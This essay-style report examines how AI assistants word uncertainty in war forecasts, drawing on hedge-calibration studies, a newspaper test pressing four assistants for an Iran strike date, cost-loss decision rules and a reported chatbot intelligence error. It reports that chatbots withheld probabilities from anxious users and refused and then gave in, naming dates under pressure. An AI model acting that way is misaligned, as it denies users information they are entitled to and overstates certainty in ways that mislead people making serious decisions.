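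Even the improved scores are poor. A model that worded every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because its decisiveness would differ from the true confidence by 0.25 on average. Hedging every claim equally is uninformative, so a high score is meaningful only if the hedging also varies with confidence. It mostly did not in the *MetaFaith* tests, where the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across the sets of questions was below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models.

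The score can also be misleading for forecasts. Suppose an assistant says "there is a 10% chance of war" in every conversation. If the judge takes the claim to be "there will be a war", it might rate the decisiveness at 0.1. The measured confidence would be 1, since none of the repeated answers contradict each other. Faithfulness would then be only 0.1, although the assistant gave the same clear estimate every time. To avoid this, the judge would have to treat "the chance of war is 10%" as the claim.

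A more direct test would be to ask an assistant for a percentage in many fresh conversations, then compare the average with the words it uses when nobody asks for a number. The studies described here instead used questions with known answers, so they don't show how closely an assistant's words match its own estimate when it forecasts a war.

### Whether a model's hedges have stable meanings

A model could use hedges differently from people and still be informative. If an assistant wrote "perhaps" only when it was about 80% confident, its developer could learn what the word meant and explain it to users. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether 13 models used hedges this consistently. It measured each model's confidence by agreement across repeated answers, then averaged that confidence over all the sentences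 containing a given hedge. It repeated this for 11 sets of questions that varied in subject and format.

The hedges' meanings were fairly stable within one set of questions but often changed between sets. Predicting GPT-5's confidence from a hedge's average confidence in another part of the same set gave an error of about 11 percentage points. Using the average from a different set gave an error of 26 points. So a developer who finds that an assistant's "likely" means 75% on science questions can't assume it means 75% on questions about war.

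Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, at 8 and 12 points, but its hedges barely differed in meaning. The standard deviation of their average confidence levels was 8% of the mean. If the mean was 80%, for example, most hedges would lie within about six points of it.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across subjects, but this was partly because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Leaving those out cut the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.86 to 0.39. For these models, whether a sentence had a hedge gave some information about confidence, but the choice between "probably" and "perhaps" gave much less. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept a consistent order even without the unhedged sentences.

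### The percentages models attach to words

Researchers can also ask a model what percentage it means by a word such as "likely". *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), an early comparison, found that GPT-4's percentages differed significantly from people's for 12 of 17 words and phrases expressing probability. The typical values for "likely" were 15 percentage points apart, while those for "almost certain" and "about even" were the same.

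*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 models with average human readings from 20 earlier studies. On average, the models ranked 11 expressions of probability in the same order as people did but gave most of them higher percentages. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The models also gave "unlikely" a higher percentage than people did, and if an assistant uses the word that way in a forecast, its user will underestimate the risk of war. The gap between models and people seemed slightly larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence was weak.

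Petridis and colleagues then tested whether models could turn a percentage into a phrase and, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a percentage. GPT-5.5's final percentage differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's differed by 6.6. Four of the smaller models had average errors above 25 points, which is the error they would get by answering 50% every time. An error of 4.5 points matters little for a 60% chance of war, but it could nearly double a 5% chance. The averages cover the whole scale, so they don't show how large the errors are for rare events.

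Models also differ from one another. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what probability words mean in medical answers and compared the results with a review of studies of people.

| Word | People's average | Four chatbots' average | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 4% | 2% and 6% |
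| Unlikely | 18% | 19% | 18% and 21% |
| Possible | 43% | 30% | 14% and 56% |
| Probable | 70% | 70% | 63% and 75% |
| Likely | 72% | 69% | 67% and 74% |
| Very likely | 84% | 82% | 77% and 90% |

The chatbots agreed closely with people on "unlikely" and "likely" but differed widely from one another on "possible". Their average for "possible" was lower than people's in this study but higher in Petridis and colleagues' study.

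The chatbots tended to follow everyday usage even where an official definition existed. European guidelines define a "common" side effect as one that affects 1 to 10% of patients, but the chatbots took the word to mean 36% on average. An assistant might make a similar mistake with an American intelligence report by saying that "unlikely" means about 19%, when ODNI defines it as 20 to 45%.

### From a known probability to a phrase

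A model that is given a forecast in numbers doesn't have to work out its own estimate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models this way. For each case, a model received 100 risk figures, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, presented as another forecasting system's output. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

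The figures came from 100 probability distributions. These combined ten levels of likelihood, from 5% to 95%, with ten levels of concentration, or how tightly the figures clustered. The six settings, none of which involved war, were floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights. The researchers ran every case ten times at each of ten temperatures, a parameter that controls how much a model's choices vary.

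Most models were fairly consistent, and GPT-5.4 used the same phrase every time for the same input. The "calibration" score was less impressive. It tests only whether stronger phrases go with larger numbers, not whether probabilities match outcomes, which is the usual meaning of calibration. A model that used "unlikely" for a 5% risk and "likely" for a 15% risk would get full credit for that pair, although "likely" is badly wrong for 15%.

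| Model | Score for likelihood | Score for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 ordered likelihoods almost perfectly. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared its phrases with percentage ranges set by experts, and the phrases were off by only about eight points on average. The other models did much worse on this comparison and tended to overstate the likelihood. GPT-5.4's result suggests that a capable assistant with a numerical estimate can usually find a suitable word for it.

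The models had much more difficulty describing how certain a forecast was. All of them, including GPT-5.4, mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". They did no better when they were given the likelihood and concentration directly instead of having to work them out from 100 figures. The researchers conclude that the difficulty is in choosing the words.

However, the low scores partly reflect how the researchers scored the answers. The score falls when a model leaves phrases unused, so a model that used only three of the seven phrases, but in perfect order, would get 0.56. Extreme phrases would also often have been unsuitable. Even the widest distribution had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, which is hardly wide enough to justify "completely uncertain".

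The main score also ranked certainty by concentration, which differs from the spread of the figures. At the lowest concentration, the standard deviation was about 3.5 points for a 5% risk and 7 points for a 45% risk, yet both counted as equally certain. When the researchers used the variance (the square of the standard deviation) instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

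The models used "somewhat uncertain" for very different forecasts, which is another reason for an assistant answering a question about war to say what makes it unsure instead of rating how unsure it is.

### Severe outcomes and anxious users

The models in that experiment had to choose a phrase, but a chatbot can usually answer without giving a definite estimate. Jackson and colleagues tested how often this happens. They wrote questions from the point of view of a patient who wants to know what words such as "rare" mean for a medical risk, and varied how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious. They counted the replies that gave no number.

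| Chatbot | All questions | Severe condition | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

Severity multiplied the odds of getting no number by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. If a chatbot left out the number half the time for calm users, the second increase would mean leaving it out 82% of the time for anxious ones. Anxious users also got replies that were 69% longer and somewhat easier to read, but they were less likely to learn the size of the risk.

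Questions about war often come from frightened users and concern severe outcomes. If assistants respond to them as these chatbots did, the people with the most at stake will be the least likely to get a probability. This is a guess, because the chatbots were explaining medical terms, not making forecasts, and the tests date from March 2025. The large differences between chatbots suggest that developers can influence this behaviour. When the researchers changed the instructions to require a number, the chatbots gave one.

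Severity or anxious wording also significantly changed the percentage the chatbot gave in 33 of 40 combinations of chatbot and word. Some change with severity may be reasonable, since people may use "rare" differently for a rash and a fatal reaction. But a user's anxiety doesn't affect how often a side effect occurs, or whether two countries will go to war. An assistant may reasonably use gentler language with a frightened user, but it should give the same probability it would give a calm user who asked the same question.

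## Answering when the user presses for a date or a verdict

A user told that war has a 10% chance may find this unhelpful and ask for a yes or no, or for the day the war will start. The request is reasonable, because someone with a flight on Saturday would rather know about Saturday than about the whole month. But a narrower answer is more likely to be wrong, and an assistant that names a day just to satisfy the user presents a guess as knowledge. In February 2026 an Israeli newspaper pressed four assistants for a date and published their answers three days before the attack it had asked about.

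### The Jerusalem Post exercise

The Jerusalem Post published its exercise on 25 February 2026. The week before, President Trump had given Iran about 10 to 15 days to make a deal. American forces were building up in the region, and talks in Geneva were due the next day. The newspaper asked Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to consider all factors and "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran". It then pressed each one to narrow its answer.

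Claude refused to give a date, saying that nobody could know it and that any answer would be made up. When pressed, it refused again and added that even the decision makers did not know yet. It later offered scenarios, giving a 40 to 45% chance of a limited strike followed by a pause and renewed diplomacy, with the greatest risk in early to mid-March. After another prompt, it named the weekend of 7 and 8 March.

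Gemini first listed events that could lead to or delay an attack, such as Iran's written response and the end of Trump's deadline. In a later "deep research" run, it gave an "exact window" of 48 hours and said the strike would "almost certainly" begin at night, when incoming missiles would be harder for Iranian air defences to detect.

ChatGPT and Grok both named a day in the first round. ChatGPT moved its date by two days after a much longer research run. Grok tied its date to the outcome of the Geneva talks. In a second run, a newer version of Grok began with a disclaimer that it could not be certain, then gave the same date.

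| Assistant | First answer | Last answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refusal | 7 or 8 March |
| Gemini | List of triggers, no date | Evening of 4 March to evening of 6 March |
| ChatGPT | 1 March (Israel time) | 3 March (US time) |
| Grok | 28 February | 28 February |

The newspaper concluded that the answers became more specific the harder it pushed, although nothing in the world had become clearer. That is true of Claude and Gemini, but ChatGPT and Grok were specific from the start, and their later answers mainly added caveats. Pressure may not explain every change, because some of the later runs also involved more research or a different version of the assistant. The exercise shows that a user can push an assistant from a refusal to a date, but one conversation with each assistant is too few to tell how often this happens.

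On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within minutes, according to The Jerusalem Post's follow-up article, people online were saying that Grok had predicted the date. Republic World's *Did AI Really Predict the Date of a US–Israel Strike on Iran* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, posted that the chatbot had "predicted the future accurately". The Post attributes the claim's spread partly to Musk's ownership of X, where people already shared breaking news and screenshots.

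The viral claim left out that Grok had forecast a limited American strike, whereas the real attack was a joint operation with Israel that began a war. It also left out that Grok had made its date conditional on the talks failing to produce a breakthrough. If 28 February had passed quietly, Grok's defenders could have said that the talks hadn't failed yet. If the attack had come on 3 March, people would probably have shared ChatGPT's answer instead.

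In its refusal, Claude said that decision makers had no date in mind, but some evidently did. After the attack, an Israeli defence official told Reuters that planners had set the launch date weeks in advance. Leaders could still have called off the attack after the date was set. Claude could have said truthfully that it had no access to their plans.

### What a date is worth

Suppose that on 25 February a forecaster saw a 60% chance of a strike in the next 14 days, from 26 February to 11 March, and had no reason to prefer one day to another. The 60% is only an illustration. The chance for each day is then

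0.60 / 14 ≈ 0.043

or about 4%. The first strike can happen on only one day, so the chances for different days add up. If four assistants each name a different day, the chance that one of them is right is 4 × 4.3%, or about 17%. So even if all four were guessing, one of them would appear to have foreseen the attack about one time in six.

The real answers covered more than four days, because two assistants gave a range and ChatGPT gave two dates.

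| Answer | Days covered | Chance of containing the first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's date | 1 | 4% |
| ChatGPT's two dates | 2 | 9% |
| Gemini's window | 2 | 9% |
| Claude's weekend | 2 | 9% |
| All of these together | 7 | 30% |
| The whole fortnight | 14 | 60% |

Together, the assistants' predictions covered half of the fortnight, so once a strike came within those two weeks, there was an even chance that at least one assistant had got the date right.

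In reality, some days were more likely than others. Trump's deadline fell between 1 and 6 March, and a senior American official had told Reuters that US forces would not all be in place until mid-March. A forecaster could use facts like these to favour some days, but judging 28 February three times as likely as any other day would raise its chance from 4% to only 11%.

Grok's success is therefore weak evidence of skill. An assistant with good reasons to put 11% on that day would be right less than three times as often as one that picked a day at random. The second run adds little, since the same system with the same news would tend to give the same answer. We would need many dated forecasts, including the ones nobody shared, to tell skill from luck.

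Giving only a date overstates certainty, and the Brier score, where lower is better, measures by how much. If a reader takes "28 February" to mean a 100% chance of a first strike that day, and the true chance is 4.3%, the expected score is 0.957. A forecast of 4.3% has an expected score of 0.041. Giving only a date also leaves out the 40% chance that no strike comes in the fortnight.

An assistant can better answer "when?" by giving the chance that the event will have happened by each of several dates. On the same assumptions, the chance of a strike is 30% by the end of 4 March, passes 50% on 9 March and reaches 60% on 11 March. The assistant can then show how fast the risk accumulates without pretending to know the day.

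### What asking again should change

If an assistant has estimated a 60% chance of a strike, it should keep that estimate however many times the user asks. Under Bayes's rule, evidence raises the odds of an event only when it is more common before such events than at other times, and a user is about as likely to insist on a date whether or not a government is planning a strike.

The assistant should also change its estimate between requests if the user mentions a report it had missed, if it finds one in a new search, or if it notices a mistake in its reasoning. The passage of time changes the estimate too. If the first seven days pass without a strike, the chance of one by the end of the 14 days falls to 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%. The chance for each remaining day rises to about 6%, because the forecaster can now rule out the days that have passed.

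Further thought can improve an estimate, but a forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way the estimate will move. If an assistant knew that thinking longer would raise its estimate from 60% to 70%, it should already be saying 70%. Over many conversations, the changes it makes when users ask "are you sure?" should therefore average about zero. If it consistently becomes more certain, it is responding to pressure, and developers can test for this.

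When a user presses for more detail, the assistant should give lower probabilities, because a narrow event can't be more likely than a broad one that includes it. A strike within the fortnight has a 60% chance, a strike on the weekend of 7 and 8 March has a 9% chance, and a strike at night on that weekend has an even lower one. In the newspaper's account, Claude gave odds for its broad scenario but not for the weekend. Spreading 45% evenly over the first 15 days of March would have given those two days about 6%.

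Gemini's remark about night-time attacks had a similar problem. The detail made the forecast sound better informed, but it also made the forecast less likely to be entirely right. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence, and people may well react in the same way here, responding more to the detail than to the lower probability.

An assistant can name a day when the user insists, as long as it gives that day's probability. It could say, "No day has more than about a 4% chance. If I had to pick one, I would pick 28 February." Putting the probability first makes it a little harder to share the date alone, though a user could still crop the probability out of a screenshot.

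An assistant should also give a probability when the user demands a yes or no. At 60%, it can answer "more likely than not, about 60%". At 10%, it can say "about 10%, so probably not". A flat "no" would be right nine times out of ten, but it would leave out a 10% chance of war, which may be enough to make someone leave a border town.

### Four ways to answer

Here are four possible replies to the newspaper's question, assuming the same illustrative 60% chance.

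| Reply | What the user can learn from it |
|---|---|
| "Nobody can know that." | The assistant will not give a date |
| "The situation is highly uncertain and could change quickly." | Very little, since it would fit a 5% or a 95% chance |
| "28 February." | A date, with no sign that it is about 96% likely to be wrong |
| "About 60% in the next two weeks, and no more than about 4% on any one day." | How likely a strike is, and how little anyone outside can say about the day |

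Refusing makes most sense when the assistant has no skill at answering the question. A date from the older models tested on Sudan, Ethiopia and other conflicts would be worthless. A date can also do harm once it spreads. The OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, an AI-generated database entry that does not represent the organisation's official views, classes the newspaper's exercise as a hazard because the answers, though they caused no harm, could plausibly lead to misinformation or escalation. If millions of people got the same date from the same assistant, some might panic-buy petrol the day before.

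These are good reasons to withhold a bare date, but much weaker reasons to withhold the probability of a strike over the coming weeks, which Claude gave only after refusing twice. An assistant that refuses and then gives in also rewards users for pushing, because a user who accepts the first answer gets no forecast, while one who persists gets a date that the assistant had said would be made up.

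A general hedge is defensible when the assistant can't search and its information is months old. It can honestly say, "I have no news since last autumn, so I can't judge this," and so direct the user to a better source. Kim and colleagues' experiment showed that hedges can also prevent misplaced trust. But if the assistant has read the day's news, answering "highly uncertain" leaves out most of what it has found.

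Sometimes the user wants a bare prediction. Someone designing a war game may need a plausible date and not care how probable it is. Anyone can also check a bare prediction, unlike a statement such as "the situation could change quickly", which can never be wrong. But the prediction can mislead people who don't know it began as a guess that the user pressed for.

A probability estimate avoids these problems only if it is calibrated. A critic could fairly call "60%" false confidence if it comes from a model with no record on such questions. An assistant with little forecasting skill should keep its estimate close to the base rate and say that it has done so. For someone asking in earnest about a war, that is still more useful than the other three replies.

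### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* and organised it around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

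The earlier Model Spec of October 2025 gave more specific advice (OpenAI, 2025). It listed predictions among the causes of uncertainty and told the model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The model was to be more explicit when the stakes were high, but by default it was to use conversational phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them.

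OpenAI has revised the document several times since. *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated advice for models that don't reason before answering. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The general approach to uncertainty may therefore have survived, but OpenAI could easily have removed the advice on percentages along with the other rules on style.

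The 2025 version also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking works for questions of fact but is hard to apply to forecasts. "There is a 60% chance of a strike" is neither right nor wrong if the strike happens, so it has no clear place in the ranking.

A ranking also doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than the next, and the best policy depends on that. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model estimates a 60% chance of a strike. A flat "yes" then has the highest expected score, at 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points, compared with 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 for a hedged "yes" and 2 for no answer. At 40%, giving no answer would beat both a flat and a hedged "yes". If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of scoring 0, the flat "yes" at 60%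 drops to 0.8 and the hedged "yes" scores best. OpenAI wrote that the ranking was no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, but it didn't assign point values to the outcomes. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score avoids this problem because the model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimates.

The examples in the 2025 version support different ways of answering a question about war. One, about why a company wants to buy another, treats it as a failure to reply only that it's hard to say and all speculation. In another, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the approved reply declines to predict it. In a third, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply flips an imaginary coin. The coin flip is harmless because the user can see that the choice is random, but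 a date for an air strike, given with a paragraph of military reasoning, doesn't show the user that it is a guess.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude, which it announced in January 2026 (*Claude's new constitution*), a month before the newspaper's exercise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al.) calls for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official body. Claude should therefore weigh a government's denial that it plans to attack, but doesn't have to accept it. Claude should also avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has", so both overclaiming and needless hedging break the rule.

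The constitution calls it "epistemic cowardice" when a model gives vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people, and counts this as a breach of honesty. It also says that an unhelpful reply is never automatically the safe choice. Claude may keep an opinion to itself, and the constitution recommends this on contested political subjects such as abortion. That could include whether a war is justified, but political reticence is a poor reason to avoid saying whether the war will start by June, because that is a question about what will happen.

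The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere assertions but not "performative" ones, which both sides understand are not the speaker's own view, such as lines in a play. A date for a war game would be performative. The newspaper's prompt was harder to classify because the journalists were testing the assistants, but a frightened person might have typed the same words. An assistant that can't tell the difference should assume the question is sincere and attach a probability to any date it gives.

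Both companies say that their models may fall short of these documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec usually describes behaviour OpenAI is aiming for up to three months ahead, and that teaching a model to express calibrated uncertainty may take different techniques from, say, teaching it to follow instructions.

Neither company's published approach settles how to word a forecast of war. The constitution's rules on honesty don't cover whether to use words or numbers. OpenAI's 2025 default favoured words, but OpenAI classed it as a guideline, which users can override simply by how they phrase a question. Someone who asks "how likely is it?" has arguably asked for a percentage, though "will there be a war?" may not count as asking for one. Developers would do well to make forecasts an exception and have the assistant give a number even when the user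 doesn't request it, because people read "likely" and "possible" so differently.

### A sample reply

Take the two invented rivals from the earlier example. On 1 January a user asks whether they will be at war by summer, and wants a straight yes or no and a date. An assistant that has searched the news could reply:

> There probably won't be a war by 30 June. I put the chance at about 7%, though anything from 5 to 10% would be reasonable. By war I mean fighting between the two armies that kills at least 25 people. Rivals like these fight in roughly 1 to 2% of years, so with no other news I would say 1% or less for six months. My estimate is higher because one army has moved field hospitals to the border. That happens much more often before wars than at other times, although most such moves are not followed by war. A second, unrelated sign of preparation would raise my estimate a lot. If the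 hospitals went back to base, I would return to about 1%. I can't offer a useful date, because I have no reason to give any single day even a 1% chance. My latest information is from 1 January.

The assistant gives its estimate in the first sentence, with the number before the words, so the user still gets a verdict. In the next sentence, it defines the event that the 7% estimate refers to.

The range comes from the earlier calculation and reflects doubt about the base rate. Giving 7% alongside the range keeps the user from settling on whichever end suits their hopes or fears.

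Stating the base rate lets the user see how much of the estimate comes from history and how much from the news. Here the news has raised the estimate at least sevenfold. A user who doubts the report about the hospitals can see that without it the chance would be 1% or less, and one who thinks the two countries are unusually hostile can argue for a higher starting point.

The reply cites only one piece of news because only that piece changed the estimate. It leaves out old grievances and recent speeches because the base rate for rivals already accounts for most of their effect.

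The sentences on what would change the estimate show the user what to watch for and how easily the figure could move. A second independent sign as strong as the first would raise it from 7% to about 43%. A user who knows this won't treat 7% as settled for the next six months.

The date of the information matters most when someone shares the reply. If the assistant says its information ends in December, a person who sees a screenshot in March can tell that the reply doesn't account for anything that happened in January or February. The date also helps the original user, who may return to the conversation after a mobilisation and reread the old estimate.

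If the user asks again for a specific day, the assistant should keep the estimate at 7% and can explain why a date wouldn't help. Spread evenly over the 181 days to 30 June, 7% is about one chance in 2,500 for each day. If the user still wants a date, the assistant can name one and state that probability.

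## Answering people who will act on the forecast

The sample reply gave the chance of war as about 7% but left the user to decide what to do about it. The same probability can be a good reason for one person to change their plans but not for another.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use a simple rule for such decisions, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Taking a precaution costs C whether or not the event happens. Someone who takes no precaution loses L if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the precaution is worth taking when

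p > C / L

Suppose leaving a border town temporarily costs a resident 2,000, and staying would cost 100,000 if fighting broke out. The resident should leave if the chance of fighting is above 2,000 / 100,000, or 2%. At a 5% chance, staying costs 5,000 on average, so the resident should leave. An American analyst could correctly call a 5% chance "very unlikely", and a resident who heard only those words might stay. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives a weather example in which the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act when the probability is above 10%.

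Here are four people who hear the same 5%, with invented costs.

| Person | Decision | Cost | Loss prevented or prize | Threshold | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Leave town | 2,000 | 100,000 | 2% | Leave |
| Traveller | Cancel a holiday | 1,500 | 6,000 | 25% | Go |
| Official | Evacuate the town | 30 million | 200 million | 15% | Wait |
| Bettor | Buy a contract that pays 1 if war starts | 0.08 | 1 | 8% | Don't buy |

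The resident should leave, but the official shouldn't order everyone out, because a full evacuation also means moving hospital patients and closing businesses. The official can take cheaper steps, such as hiring buses in advance. If that costs 100,000 and would save 10 million in a war, it is worth doing if the probability of war is above 1%.

An official may also need the reasoning behind a forecast. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) argues that forecasting is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision makers think through a problem together. An assistant can preserve some of that benefit by showing its base rate and evidence so that officials can debate them.

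In the rule, p is the chance that the user suffers the loss, which is usually lower than the chance of war. The 7% in the sample reply covers any fighting that kills at least 25 people. If such fighting would reach the resident's town one time in four, the risk there is 1.75%, just below the threshold. A six-month forecast also can't be compared with the cost of two weeks in a hotel, because the resident would be back home for most of those six months.

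The rule minimises losses on average, so it suits people who can absorb a bad outcome. A family that a loss would ruin has reason to leave at a lower probability. Few people can put a number on how bad being killed would be, so an assistant can offer a comparison instead. At 5%, leaving makes sense if the harm would be more than 20 times as bad as the trouble of going.

### Why the probability should stay the same

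An assistant that estimates a 5% chance should say 5% to all four people, even if it wants the resident to be safe. If it told them 20%, the traveller would still go, but the official would order a needless evacuation and the bettor would pay 8 cents for a contract worth 5. Saying 1% to calm people down would be just as harmful, because the resident would stay.

Giving each person a different number wouldn't solve this, because the assistant rarely knows what a user stands to lose, and users share answers. A cautious user might also allow for the danger twice, once by relying on the inflated number and again by acting at a low probability. Once people learn that an assistant exaggerates, they will discount its figures and treat an accurate 20% as if it were 5%.

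If people ignore small probabilities, the assistant should explain the number better rather than exaggerate it. It can say, "The chance is about 5%. That is high enough that I would leave if I could do so cheaply." It can then give different users different advice while giving them all the same probability.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A resident who leaves whenever the danger is 5% can expect 19 out of 20 departures to be unnecessary. The policy is still sound, even though it usually looks foolish afterwards, because 20 departures cost 40,000 and prevent one loss of 100,000. A missed warning costs this resident as much as 50 false alarms.

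CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives a formula for the average cost of following a set of forecasts:

average cost = (hits × C + false alarms × C + misses × L) / N

A hit is a precaution followed by the event, and N is the number of forecasts. In the earlier example, ten of 100 months had fighting. The better forecaster gave a 40% chance of fighting in each of 20 tense months, and eight of them had fighting. For each of the other 80 months the forecast was 2.5%, and two had fighting. Suppose residents can leave for a month at a time, and lose 100,000 if they are at home when fighting starts.

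| Cost of leaving for a month | Average monthly cost with only the base rate | With the forecasts | With perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 (always leave) | 2,000 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 (either policy) | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 (never leave) | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The forecasts are equally accurate in every row but help only the people in the middle row. Someone who can leave for 2,000 should go even when the forecast is 2.5%, and someone for whom leaving costs 50,000 should stay even when it is 40%. CAWCR notes that forecasts are worth most to people whose threshold equals the base rate, which is 10% here.

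These sums assume that people act on every warning, and critics of low thresholds doubt that they will. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate q, the probability that someone acts when a warning comes. The expected cost after a warning is then

q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

Suppose leaving costs 2,000 and the authorities warn people every month. If everyone obeys, the average cost is 2,000 a month. With the same obedience, warning only in the 20 tense months would bring the average to 2,400. But nine out of ten monthly warnings would be false alarms. If that cut compliance to 50%, the average cost of monthly warnings would rise to 6,000. If the authorities warned only in tense months and 90% of people complied, the average would be 3,160. The compliance figures are invented, but they show how warning less often can protect people better.

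There is evidence that false alarms make people less likely to comply with warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) covers American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, and a one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths. The study compared places, so other differences between them could explain part of the effect.

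In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants repeatedly decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. Participants followed the advice less and made worse decisions when the computer gave more false alarms, although a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

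Neither study concerned war, where people may live under threat for years and can lose their homes if they leave. Still, the ice experiment supports giving a probability over just telling people to leave. A user who heard "5%" and left has less reason to feel deceived if nothing happens, and people who would leave at different levels of risk can all use the same figure.

### The Chinese ship

A false alarm sends a resident on an unnecessary journey, but an armed force that acts on one can start the fighting it meant to prevent. CNN reported a near miss of this kind in September 2026. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The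 military planned to intercept the ship.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how CNN's sources explained the mistake. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and classified intercepts, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up its conclusion in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like conventional analysis. Officials examined the report more closely just before the operation and called off the intercept.

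The account relies on anonymous sources, and not all of them support every part of it. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints a passage from CNN's story that gives the number of sources for the main claims.

| Claim or question | Basis in CNN's reporting |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
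| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not determine this |

It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, as Ornedo (2026) notes in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. A defence official neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

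The claim that the error nearly started a war is one person's judgment of what would have followed. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* expected a boarding to cause a significant diplomatic incident, which is a more modest claim. It also calls the error a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made the cargo up. The real cargo is unknown, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented the components or misread a genuine entry in the manifest.

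The chatbot was wrong about a present fact, so the case doesn't show how well AI forecasts wars. But a forecaster who believed the report would have raised their estimate of the chance of a clash between the United States and China, just as the false rumour about Chinese cargo planes in Tehran could have distorted forecasts in 2025.

The published accounts don't show whether the chatbot's answer included a hedge, so we can't tell whether better wording would have stopped the operation. A hedge in its first answer could also have disappeared when the analyst used AI to write the report. An assistant that drafts such a report should state the source of each claim beside it, for example "a chatbot inferred the cargo from the manifest, and nobody has inspected it".

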